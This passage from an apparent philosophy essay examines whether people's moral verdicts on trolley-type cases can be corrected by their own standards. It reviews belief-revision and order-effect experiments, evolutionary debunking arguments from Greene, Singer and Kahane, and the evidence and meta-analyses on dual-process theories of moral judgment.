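The person may give up the standard itself. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied a principle most people accept: in matters of life and death, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". This principle conflicts with what nearly everyone thinks about the *transplant case*, in which a doctor could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

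In the first experiment, 195 people read six short stories online. Half of them read the transplant case last, while a control group never saw it. Everyone then rated several statements, including the principle, on a slider from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The slider had no numbers, to make it hard for people to remember and repeat their answers. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with it less than the control group did, both immediately and after the delay.

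A second experiment, which 117 people completed, gave the same result. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read the transplant case would give the principle the higher rating about 80% of the time. Two extra groups rated the principle only after the delay, and for them the figure was 67%. This result makes it less likely that people lowered their ratings only to look consistent to the experimenters, who had also hidden the study's purpose by mixing in unrelated stories and statements.

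The experiments show that a widely accepted principle can lose support when people read a case in which they think it gives the wrong verdict. They don't quite show that people faced a choice between the principle and their verdict and kept the verdict. Participants judged the transplant case only once, so they had no chance to change their verdict, and nobody pointed out the conflict to them. They also didn't rate the principle before reading the case, so the evidence of a change comes from comparing two groups. The finding is easy to reverse, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do when they cite the paper as evidence that people who notice such a conflict sometimes change their mind about the verdict.

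Horne and colleagues also allow that some participants may not have been thinking of killing an innocent person when they read "whatever means necessary". These people would have discovered that the sentence committed them to more than they believed. They needed a better statement of their standards, but the standards themselves may not have changed. So we can't infer that someone has revised her values just because she withdraws a principle, and we can't infer that she slipped just because her verdicts conflict.

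The lottery experiments gave a misleadingly tidy picture of conflict, with a rule on one side and choices on the other. Helen's position is more like this:

1. If two acts would each kill one person and save five, they are either both permissible or both wrong.
2. The bystander may throw the switch.
3. Nobody may push the man off the bridge.

These three claims cannot all be true, but any two of them can. Someone who gives up the third accepts the outcome-based verdict in both cases. Someone who gives up the second thinks that we may not kill in either case, and someone who gives up the first distinguishes the cases, as Thomson did in 1985. Each of these positions fits the choices of some of Barak-Corren and Bazerman's participants. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which claim to give up, so a corrector who says that the footbridge verdict was the slip needs a further reason to single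 it out.

The person's own confidence is one such reason, since people may reasonably keep the claim they are surest of and adjust the others to it. Data from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give a rough idea of which verdicts people hold most steadily. Of their six dilemmas, the transplant and footbridge cases produced the fewest reversals after a week, 8% and 10%. Between the second and third sessions, the figures were 6% and 7%. A steady verdict may still be false, and nearly unanimous verdicts will look steady partly because few people are near the middle of the scale. But steadiness matters for the endorsement test because these are the verdicts a person is least likely to take back.

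### How firm the standards are

All this assumes that Helen's standards don't change while we compare her verdicts with them. Some evidence suggests that stated standards guide verdicts. Tania Lombrozo (2009) found that people who agreed more with utilitarian principles gave more utilitarian verdicts in trolley cases, though the fit was far from perfect. Horne and colleagues cite this result to show that their participants did not agree to such principles thoughtlessly. Lombrozo also found that only people with outcome-based commitments moderated their verdicts when she presented contrasting cases side by side. This makes sense, since the others had no standard that required the same verdict in both. Similarly, Bartels (2008) found that how strongly people endorsed rules against causing harm affected whether they approved of damaging a resource to prevent greater damage, at least when they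 judged each decision on its own.

But verdicts may also influence the standards. A person who has just refused to push the man may then accept a principle that justifies her refusal, and if we treat that principle as the standard, her verdict will pass the test automatically. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for this effect among people who ought to have settled views. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the pushing or the trap-door case, in random order, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

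The order of the cases changed the ratings, especially for the switch case. People who saw the switch first gave it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while people who saw it after a case in which a man's death is used as a means gave it 4.2. The rating for pushing was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Of those who saw the switch first, 24% rated it the same as pushing, compared with 45% of those who saw pushing first. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else. Among the 99 professors specializing in ethics, the share who gave their two cases the same rating was 26% when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

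Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but showed order effects of the same size. Reflection also made them less likely to rate the switch and footbridge cases the same: 39% did, against 54% of the rest.

The order effect may arise because people who have condemned pushing then judge the switch more harshly to be consistent. If so, their later verdict depends on which case happened to come first, and a corrector who starts with the footbridge will tend to leave people stricter than one who starts with the switch. The footbridge may also remind people that the man on the side track has not agreed to die. That matters to the switch case, so they would be right to change their rating. A morally irrelevant order of presentation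 can prompt morally relevant thoughts, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether some order effects are rational.

After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving others is morally worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving others. In a 2012 study, the order of the cases had apparently influenced philosophers' answers, with 62% endorsing the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. The new study did not replicate that finding. The figures were 59% with the switch case first and 62% with it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 66 of the philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few to tell whether the first result was a fluke. Still, on this evidence, the order of the cases affected the philosophers' principles less than their verdicts.

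But the principles people endorsed depended partly on which case they had rated. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine if they had rated pushing a man and 50% if they had rated dropping him through a trap door. The doctrine treats these acts alike, since both use his death as a means. People who were repelled by the push seem to have taken the doctrine as a convenient reason for their verdict. Among philosophers the difference was smaller, 63% against 57%, and could be chance. The case they had seen did clearly affect their view of another principle. Of those who had seen the trap door, 32% thought it better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, against 22% of those who had seen the push.

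These results support asking people for their standards before they judge any cases, as the endorsement test requires. They also suggest a way to identify standards that people follow but can't state. Well over half of the philosophers, and about half of everyone else, endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they saw it spelled out, far more than had stated it unprompted in the earlier research. A corrector could describe several principles neutrally at the start and ask which ones the person accepts. The person might still accept a principle because it sounds respectable, so the corrector would want to check whether it predicts their later verdicts.

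Asking first doesn't help if the answers change from week to week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the stability of verdicts with that of agreement with general moral statements, using correlations between people's answers on two occasions. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first answers are no help in predicting the second. For the six dilemmas it was 0.66. A questionnaire that measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity gave correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 in one study and between 0.46 and 0.75 in another. So we have no good reason to think that general standards are much more stable than verdicts on cases. (The comparison is rough, because a score that averages several answers will usually look steadier than any one of them.)

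People can have standards despite this instability, but a single session is weak evidence of what those standards are. If Helen changes a verdict to fit a principle on Tuesday and rejects the principle the following week, the correction may have been one more fluctuation. Asking her about the principle again later takes little effort, and it would separate her settled standards from her passing ones better than any amount of explanation in the first session.

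A Swedish experiment raises the more troubling possibility that people do not recognize their own standards. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked passers-by to fill in a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, and then to explain some of their answers. The survey sheet was rigged so that when participants turned back to it, two of the statements had reversed their meaning while the ratings stayed the same. A person who had agreed that some act could be permissible now appeared to have agreed that it could not. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many of these people argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

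Inattention partly explains why people fail to notice a changed sentence in a survey, and some of the statements were abstract enough that people may have had no strong opinion about them. People can also argue fluently for a view they don't hold. But someone who will defend a standard merely because it is presented as her own may accept a correction for the same reason. If an AI judge slightly misstated Helen's principle before pointing out the conflict, she could sincerely agree to a correction based on something she never believed. Quoting her exact words, and letting her amend them before she sees which verdict they conflict with, would reduce that risk.

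## The argument from evolutionary origins

Helen's two trolley verdicts together conflict with the claim that the cases are alike, but the conflict does not show which of the three she should give up. Some philosophers think that human evolution can settle the question. They argue that natural selection left people with a horror of killing at close quarters for reasons unrelated to right and wrong, so Helen should distrust her footbridge verdict.

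### The cause of a belief and its justification

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the form that such arguments share. The cause of a belief usually has no bearing on whether we should accept it. His example is a suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation grew out of a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, anyone who rejects the theory has to find a fault in Marx's reasons for it. But suppose a woman decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Her beliefs are unjustified, because the toss has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls a process like this *off-track*. Once she learns that an off-track process produced one of her beliefs, she can't justifiably go on holding it unless she has some other support. The argument runs as follows:

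1. *Causal premise.* Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process is off-track.
3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief in the claim is unjustified.

The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth helps to explain it. An off-track cause somewhere in the belief's history is not enough, because every belief has one. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity. Similarly, the premise fails if Marx's illness only drew his attention to alienation, or if he later found good reasons for the theory and held it because of them.

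Moral intuitions are a good target for this kind of argument because people don't infer them from anything. If Helen can no longer rely on her intuition about the footbridge, she may have no other reason for her verdict. She could appeal to a general principle, such as Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, but this helps only if she has grounds for the principle that don't depend on the footbridge verdict or others like it.

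### Why pushing feels worse than throwing a switch

Greene's evolutionary story supplies the causal premise. Violence at close quarters goes back a long way among our primate ancestors, and it is much older than the human capacity for abstract reasoning. As Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, points out, our ancestors were able to hurt one another on purpose but needed to cooperate to survive. He thinks we should therefore expect people to have innate reactions against basic forms of personal violence, and expect these reactions to be powerful but primitive. Throwing a switch does not provoke such a reaction, which leaves people free to compare the numbers of deaths. (Greene also offers evidence from brain scans that the two cases engage different kinds of thinking, which raises separate questions.)

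Singer took up this suggestion and argued that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only in the last two hundred years. On this argument, Helen's belief that she may not push the man is unjustified because it rests on an intuition that evolution explains, and natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is right.

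Helen may reply that she has reasons, and that philosophers such as Thomson have worked them out in detail. Greene answers with the story of Alice, who goes on many dates and explains her preferences in terms of wit, charm and kindness. A friend notices that she has liked every man of at least six foot four and nobody shorter. The friend can tell, without examining Alice's explanations, that they are beside the point. Greene thinks that defenders of duty-based verdicts are in the same position, because they produce complicated theories of rights that happen to forbid what people find emotionally repellent. He calls deontology "a kind of moral confabulation", meaning that its defenders sincerely make up reasons for verdicts that come from somewhere else. Kant could have explained the coincidence by supposing that God gave people suitable emotions, but someone who thinks those emotions came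 from natural selection has no such explanation.

The comparison with Alice is weaker than it seems. A philosopher who builds a theory to fit her considered judgments, as Rawls recommended, will end up with one that agrees with them. This is suspicious only if the judgments were poor evidence, which Greene needs to show. The cases also differ because pushing a man to his death has a great deal to do with his rights, while height has nothing to do with wit.

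We should also be cautious about the evolutionary story. Kahane calls the causal premise an extremely ambitious empirical claim, and says that the explanations philosophers have offered fall far short of the detail it needs. But he warns against dismissing them too easily, since the debunker needs only to make it likely that some explanation of this general kind is true. It would not help Helen to learn that her reaction spread through the population by chance, or that it is a by-product of some other adaptation, since that would make it even more like a coin toss. The debunker does need there to be an innate disposition that pushes people towards the verdict.

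In the survey of 42 countries, more people in each country would throw the switch than push. We would expect this if there were such a disposition, but also if people everywhere had noticed a real moral difference. A reaction against close-up violence can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same survey found less approval for turning the trolley in the loop case than in the ordinary switch case, although nobody touches the workman in either.

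### An unjustified belief may still be true

If both premises are true, it follows only that Helen is not justified in thinking it wrong to push the man. Pushing him may still be wrong, just as a coin toss may happen to give the right answer. She also hasn't gained a reason to think that she ought to push him. Losing her support for one view may make the opposite view look better by comparison, but Kahane points out that someone may be able to debunk that view too.

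The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the evolutionary explanation of an attitude proves even less. People care more about future pain than past pain, and evolution readily explains why. Parfit held that this explanation neither supports nor undermines the attitude. It only means that we can't cite everyone's sharing the attitude as evidence that it is justified, since everyone would share it whether or not it was. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because a belief that rests on intuition alone has no support left once we have explained the intuition away, although new support may turn up. This matters for Helen because most people who judge such cases differently can't say why, and she may be one of them.

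Singer wants to show that we should push the man, so he needs a second claim. According to the reconstruction in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland 2019), Singer holds that evolution does not explain the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, because our ancestors would have gained no reproductive advantage from caring about the deaths of strangers. If Singer is right, the argument removes Helen's reason for refusing and leaves the reason for pushing intact.

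### Whether the argument also undermines concern for strangers

Kahane doubts that Singer can separate the two. Greene writes that he is uncomfortable saying, in effect, that he ignores the suffering of distant people because an accident of evolution made him insensitive to it, and that he is perfectly justified in doing so. Kahane argues that a selfish person could be just as uncomfortable saying that she sacrifices her own welfare for others because an accident of evolution made her sensitive to their suffering, and that she is perfectly justified in doing so.

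If evolution explains why Helen treats the child in the pond differently from the child in the famine, it also explains why she cares about the child in the pond. She can become consistent by helping both or neither, and the evolutionary explanation gives her no reason to prefer helping both. Singer can answer that reason extends her concern from the near child to the distant one. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in his backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest. Likewise, if the debunker has taken away our justification for caring about those close to us, we can't recover it by caring about everyone.

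Cultural origins, as well as evolutionary ones, may cause trouble for Singer. He has suggested that people's views on abortion and euthanasia may come from two thousand years of Christianity. The philosopher Folke Tersman observes that the same could be true of impartial concern for everyone, and Nietzsche made a similar claim about Western morality in general.

A *local* debunking argument targets only some moral beliefs, while a *global* one targets all of them. Philosophers have defended global arguments without aiming to promote outcome-based verdicts. Richard Joyce argues that we can explain how humans came to have a moral sense without supposing that any moral belief is true. He draws on Darwin, who remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for thinking our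 moral beliefs true or false, though he thinks we have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

Sharon Street poses a dilemma for objectivists. She argues that our evaluative beliefs, both moral beliefs and beliefs about what is good for us, are "thoroughly saturated with evolutionary influence". Objectivists have to say how this influence relates to the objective truth about value. If they say that natural selection favored people who saw that truth, they are making an implausible scientific claim. If they say there is no relation, then selection has pushed our beliefs in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of those beliefs are probably wrong. Street finds this skeptical conclusion implausible too, and rejects objectivism to avoid it.

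Greene and Singer already accept that natural selection does not track moral truth, so they can resist the global argument only by disputing its causal premise. Kahane gives them some support by arguing that beliefs about value vary so much between cultures and periods that evolution is very unlikely to straightforwardly explain all of them. If it has influenced some more than others, perhaps we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion to that influence. But he thinks that thoroughly purging evolution's influence would remove many more beliefs than Singer expects, including familiar ones about pleasure, pain and death, and that whatever survived would probably look more like Nietzsche's ethics than Singer's.

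### Universal benevolence and the badness of pain

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek tried to meet the challenge in 2012 by appealing to a principle from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. The principle, which they call *universal benevolence*, holds that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. They argue that evolution can explain why people favor themselves and their children, because people who do so leave more descendants. It might also explain why people cooperate with strangers who could be useful or dangerous, but it would not lead anyone to care about strangers for their own sake. Even biologists who think that selection acts on whole groups expect it to produce kindness within the group and hostility towards outsiders. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people who accept universal benevolence after careful reflection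 do so through reason, which evolved because it was generally useful and also allows us to grasp moral truths.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants all of this for the sake of argument but replies that it isn't enough. Universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is empty without an account of well-being. No evaluative belief is easier to explain by evolution than the belief that pain is bad. Street gives the example of an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine Helen's belief that she should put her own children first, it also undermines her belief that suffering is bad.

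Kahane goes through the ways out and argues that each of them also rescues the beliefs that de Lazari-Radek and Singer want to debunk.

- They could say that we can see by reason that pain is bad, whatever evolution inclined us to think. But many people say the same about giving priority to their own children, and Sidgwick himself found the principle of self-interest as evident as universal benevolence.
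- They could take it as given that pain is bad, and add that evolution happened to steer us towards a truth. If this is legitimate, parents may also take it as given that they owe more to their own children.
- They could deny that evolution explains the belief about pain. Yet their own argument depends on such an explanation, because a tendency to favor oneself and one's children would have been little use to ancestors who had no idea what was good for them.

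De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest instead that if we can debunk every theory of well-being, none has an advantage over the others, and we can go on weighing them as before. Kahane compares this to a dispute among cult members about why their leader is so great. If they discover that they all believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume the dispute. The comparison is fair as long as the members have no other evidence of his greatness.

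The same problem affects the footbridge case. The reason to push the man is that five deaths are worse than one, which assumes that death is bad for the people who die. It is hard to think of a belief that natural selection would favor more. So if the argument works as Kahane thinks it must, Helen has no justified verdict about the footbridge either way.

*Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) argues that if universal benevolence owed nothing to natural selection, this would count against it. Accurate perception and sound reasoning are common among humans because they helped our ancestors survive. If selection had no part in producing a moral intuition, we need to know what else could have made it accurate. McKay considers culture, but ideas spread because they attract converts or make societies richer and stronger, and none of that requires them to be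 true. He also doesn't think careful reflection would help, because someone who reasons about morality has to start from moral notions that evolution has shaped, just as a scientist with bad data can't improve it by thinking hard. His argument targets objectivists in general and threatens duty-based and outcome-based intuitions equally, so it doesn't help Helen. But it does suggest that freedom from evolutionary influence is a poor test of which intuitions to keep.

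### A narrower argument

Cosker-Rowland thinks the critics go too far in concluding that local arguments can never work. Some of them assume that a belief is undermined if we would hold it even if it were false. But a jury with fingerprints, DNA and eyewitnesses would also convict an innocent man if a vast conspiracy had framed him, and jurors are still justified in believing the evidence. A belief is undermined when we have good reason to think that something distorted it. Suppose that Blake is convinced by data on a new therapy. The experimenters then tell her that they secretly and successfully primed half of the participants to be convinced, and that they can't say which half she was in. She should now doubt her conclusion, though the mere possibility of manipulation would not have been reason enough to doubt it.

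On this view a debunker can keep a moral belief as long as he has no good reason to think that its source is unreliable. He doesn't have to prove that the source is reliable. This answers the worry that someone could invent a debunking story about any moral belief, because an invented story is not a good reason to distrust a belief's source.

It also produces an awkward result for Singer. Many people find it self-evident that there is a strong reason not to kill or assault an innocent stranger, whatever benefits might follow. If evolution would not make us care about strangers for their own sake, it does not explain this intuition either. The intuition then survives as well as universal benevolence does, and it applies to the man on the bridge, who is a stranger. One could object that selection is imprecise, and that a horror of hurting relatives spilled over to everyone else. Cosker-Rowland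 replies that this disputes the claim about evolution and strangers, which the critics of local arguments had agreed to grant. The objection would not help Singer anyway, since concern for the welfare of relatives might have spilled over in the same way.

Cosker-Rowland concludes that evolutionary arguments can't decide between whole moral theories, but may undermine particular kinds of reasons. These may include reasons to favor ourselves and our families, and reasons to keep promises and punish wrongdoers for its own sake. Communities whose members believed in keeping promises and punishing wrongdoers for its own sake would have found it easier to make and enforce agreements, whether or not those beliefs were true. Cosker-Rowland assumes the evolutionary explanation of partiality for the sake of argument, but defends in outline the explanation of our beliefs about promises and punishment,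 and thinks the two explanations are equally strong.

### What the debunker has to assume

Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, not truth as such. As Vavova explains in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, this alone does not show that evolved beliefs are unreliable. Our beliefs about tigers are reliable because people with false beliefs about tigers tended to be killed by them. To show that moral beliefs are different, the debunker must add that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones. Most people would agree, since they don't think we have a duty to produce as many babies as possible, but they agree because they already have some idea of what our duties are.

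The global debunker faces a dilemma. If we may rely on some moral beliefs in answering the debunker, we can start with the beliefs that pain is bad and survival good. Natural selection inclined us towards both, so not all the moral beliefs it gave us are false, and we can use what we know to correct the rest. If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, then for all we know morality consists of exactly what evolution inclined us to believe, and we have no reason to think we are mistaken.

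The first option looks like cheating. Someone whose optometrist suspects that he is color-blind can't refute her by pointing to a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to him. But Vavova argues that if we rule out such answers, the debunker loses his own evidence. He might compare evolution to drawing a name from a hat that contains all 45 American presidents in order to find out who was the nineteenth. We know the result is almost certainly wrong because we know something important about the subject, namely that the slip we draw has no connection to who held the office. The debunker has to show that evolution and morality are equally unconnected, and he can't do so while professing to know nothing about morality. He can still demand that we prove our moral beliefs from scratch, but we couldn't prove our beliefs about tables and chairs that way either, for reasons that have nothing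 to do with evolution.

Vavova's argument does less damage to a local debunker, who can admit that he takes some moral claims for granted, but it matters which ones. To show that evolution misled Helen about the footbridge, Greene and Singer have to assume that it makes no moral difference whether one kills with one's hands or by throwing a switch. This is close to Berker's complaint that the argument rests on an ordinary moral claim. If Helen accepts that claim, and the manner of killing was her only reason for treating the cases differently, she should change one of her verdicts wherever her reaction came from. If she does not accept it, the evolutionary story gives her no reason to think that her reaction misled her.

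### Helen learns where her intuition came from

If a corrector tells Helen the evolutionary story and she believes all of it, he must still find a conflict with standards she already holds. The endorsement test allows him to tell her facts, but it also requires that conflict. She has said that it is wrong to push the man, but nothing about how she came to be horrified by the idea, and learning that history does not contradict anything else she believes. Evolution, if Greene is right, helped give her the standard, whereas tiredness or a misread question would have interfered with her applying it.

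The debunker can object that Helen does have a relevant standard, because like almost everyone she thinks people should not hold beliefs they got by tossing a coin. But this standard applies to her reaction to the footbridge case only if she agrees that the reaction is no more connected to the truth than a coin toss. She thinks killing an innocent man is wrong, so a tendency to recoil from it seems to her to have led to the right answer. She might be mistaken, but Vavova holds that evidence of error has to be "a good reason by our own lights", and the debunker has yet to give Helen one.

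Some people do have standards that rule out judgments with certain origins. If Alice sincerely believes that height should not matter in a partner, she can see from her friend's statistics that she has been breaking her own rule. The philosopher Roger Crisp proposes asking whether a moral intuition is merely a gut reaction or a product of one's upbringing. If Helen had already adopted a similar rule, not to trust any moral reaction that exists only because it helped her ancestors reproduce, then a well-supported evolutionary explanation would reveal a slip, because she would have relied on a reaction that she should have set aside by her own standards.

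To find out whether Helen holds such a rule, a corrector should ask her before he mentions the footbridge. He should also tell her what else the rule might require her to give up, such as her belief that pain is bad and her special concern for her children. She may then withdraw the rule, much as people who had read the transplant case agreed less with the principle of saving the most lives. If she wants to apply the rule to her belief about pushing but not to her belief about pain, something other than their origin must matter to her, and the corrector should ask what it is.

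Even if she keeps the rule and gives up her verdict, she has only stopped believing that it is wrong to push the man. An AI judge that then recorded her as believing she ought to push him would be adding a verdict she had not given, and would need another of her standards to support it.

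## The argument that duty-based verdicts are automatic responses

The evolutionary argument is about where Helen's horror of pushing came from, but Greene also argues from how she reaches her verdict now. He thinks that duty-based verdicts are typically quick emotional reactions, that outcome-based verdicts typically come from conscious reasoning, and that in cases like the footbridge we should trust the reasoning. This argument doesn't depend on the evolutionary one, which matters because Greene has partly changed his mind about the history. He once suggested that people have an innate reaction against harming others up close, but in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) he is "increasingly convinced" that they mostly learn it.

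### A camera with two modes

Many psychologists distinguish two kinds of mental processing. Automatic processing is fast, effortless and unconscious, as when you recognize a friend's face. Controlled processing is slower and takes conscious effort, as when you do long division. A *dual-process theory* explains behavior by how the two interact. Greene's version holds that automatic processing tends to produce duty-based moral verdicts, while controlled processing tends to produce outcome-based ones.

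In a 2013 talk, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene compared the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, which is more flexible but less efficient. Greene thinks a good moral judge needs both, as a good photographer does. Someone who sees a child drowning should jump in without weighing reasons, because there is no time. But if the water is so dangerous that she would drown without saving the child, she does better to stop and think. On this theory, people's horror at pushing a man off a bridge comes from an automatic setting that few override.

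Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, separates the theory's claim that duty-based verdicts come from automatic processing from its claim that outcome-based verdicts come from controlled processing. Either could be true without the other. He largely accepts the first, since it is unsurprising that people distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case by intuition. The second is controversial, and it makes outcome-based verdicts look more considered than duty-based ones. Kahane also warns against equating "emotional" with "automatic". Our sense that a sentence is ungrammatical is automatic but not emotional, while the feeling of being torn between two options arises only when we think hard.

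### Brain scans, digits and damaged brains

In 2001 and 2004, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people judging moral dilemmas. They classed a dilemma as "personal" if the agent seriously injures a particular person and does not merely deflect an existing threat, as in the footbridge case, and as "impersonal" otherwise, as in the switch case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that neuroscientists link to emotion, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in regions they link to reasoning, such as the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The 2004 study also found that, in difficult personal dilemmas, people who accepted the harm showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in a region involved in handling conflict than people who rejected it.

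The comparison between personal and impersonal dilemmas is between types of case, and only the 2004 comparison is between types of verdict. Inferring a kind of thinking from a brain region is also risky. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) lists the regions that Greene's team connected with each kind of verdict, and the inferior parietal lobe and the posterior cingulate cortex are on both lists.

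If people have to overcome a reaction to reach an outcome-based verdict on the footbridge case, those verdicts should take longer. Greene's team reported in 2001 that they took longer, but the difference disappeared when researchers used better-matched cases. Greene has said that he learned of the problem after publication and that it was one of his reasons for running another experiment in 2008.

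In that experiment, 82 students read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time, with digits scrolling underneath. Some also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the dual-process account, reports that the researchers predicted this extra task would make outcome-based verdicts slower, less frequent, or both. The task slowed those verdicts and left duty-based ones unaffected. But Kahane points out that it did not make outcome-based verdicts less frequent, which is a problem if people need controlled reasoning to reach them. Perhaps the distracted students compensated by taking longer. Even so, the prediction was rather easy to confirm, because either effect would have counted.

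The most direct evidence about emotion comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, who lose much of their capacity for social emotion. In several studies they gave more outcome-based verdicts on personal dilemmas than other people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that emotion helps cause the usual verdict on the footbridge case. This seems reasonable, but it supports only the first half of Greene's theory. Nothing about these patients suggests that they reason more than others, and the Encyclopedia describes them as having outcome-based *intuitions*. The emotion is also not literally a gut reaction, since duty-based verdicts became more common when Kahane and his colleagues gave people a drug that reduces physical arousal.

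### Duty-based verdicts that take effort

Kant held that we must not lie even to prevent a murder, but most people find it obvious that we should. Their immediate verdict is the outcome-based one, and they would have to resist it to side with Kant. Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, argues that researchers overlooked such cases. They compared an outcome-based verdict that most people find shocking with a duty-based one that most people find natural, so the differences they found may have come from going against intuition rather than from whether the verdict was based on duty or outcomes.

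Kahane and his colleagues tested this with brain scans. They collected unreflective verdicts from 18 people, counted a verdict as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it, and counted the opposite verdict as counterintuitive. They then scanned other people as they judged the cases. Brain activity was similar for duty-based and outcome-based verdicts when both were counterintuitive, and also when both were intuitive. The study has the usual weaknesses of brain imaging, as do the studies they criticize.

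Kahane also doubts that the people who would push the man are reasoning as utilitarians. Utilitarianism, in the simple form debated here, requires us to do whatever produces the most well-being, so it makes pushing a duty. When researchers let people distinguish what is permissible from what is required, almost everyone who accepts pushing calls it merely permissible. They seem to recognize a reason to reduce harm, but so do most people who believe in duties. Some of the evidence that reflective people favor sacrifice has a similar flaw. Two of the studies Kahane examines linked reflection to favoring sacrifice only in personal dilemmas where the victim would die whatever the agent did, and many duty-based views allow the sacrifice in those cases.

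Other experiments suggest that people don't need to reflect to notice which outcome is better. Białek and De Neys, in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, gave people dilemmas while they performed a demanding second task. Those who gave duty-based verdicts were still less confident, and found the judgment harder, when the other option had the better outcome. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer once under pressure and then again after taking their time. In their fourth study, 101 people first had to answer quickly while remembering a pattern of dots. Most of those who ended with an outcome-based verdict had given it the first time, so reflection had not led them to it.

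### Where the evidence stands

Experiments that hurry people or slow them down have produced conflicting results. Suter and Hertwig found in 2011 that time pressure made outcome-based verdicts rarer. Bago and De Neys found no effect, and Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, in four experiments with 2,264 people in total, found that time pressure made these verdicts more common. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports an experiment with about 1,100 people in which 48.6% of verdicts were outcome-based under time pressure and 45.3% after a delay, a difference that could be due to chance.

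Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers distracted people, tired them out, prompted them to reflect or to trust their feelings, or controlled how long they had to answer. Rehren expresses the effect as a fraction of the normal spread in people's answers, and a positive number means reflection moved them towards the outcome-based verdict. An effect of 0.2 is small by convention.

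| Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only personal dilemmas | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only personal dilemmas that divide people | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Researchers checked that the method worked, and it had | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| All, with one correction for unpublished results | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All, with a second correction | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

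The personal dilemmas matter most because Greene and his colleagues had recommended them as the proper test of the theory. Rehren made the corrections because suspiciously few small published studies went against the theory. The second correction method tends to overcorrect, so its negative result is better read as no effect than as a reversal. Greene's defenders can point to the fourth row, since a study can't test the theory if its method fails to make people more or less reflective. But even there the effect is small, and that group did not differ reliably from the rest.

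A year later, *Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a larger analysis, combined 731 results from 139 studies and found that intuitive processing favored duty-based verdicts, with an odds ratio of 1.18. If half of those with time to reflect say that we must not push the man, this ratio means that about 54% of those answering intuitively would say so. Rahal (2025), one of the four researchers, wrote "It's complicated" when announcing the finding online.

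The two analyses hardly disagree, although only one found a statistically significant effect. By the usual conversion, an odds ratio of 1.18 is about 0.09 on Rehren's scale, well within the range he gives for all studies. People who answer intuitively are probably slightly more inclined to give duty-based verdicts. But if we guessed from someone's verdict whether she had reflected, we would very often be wrong.

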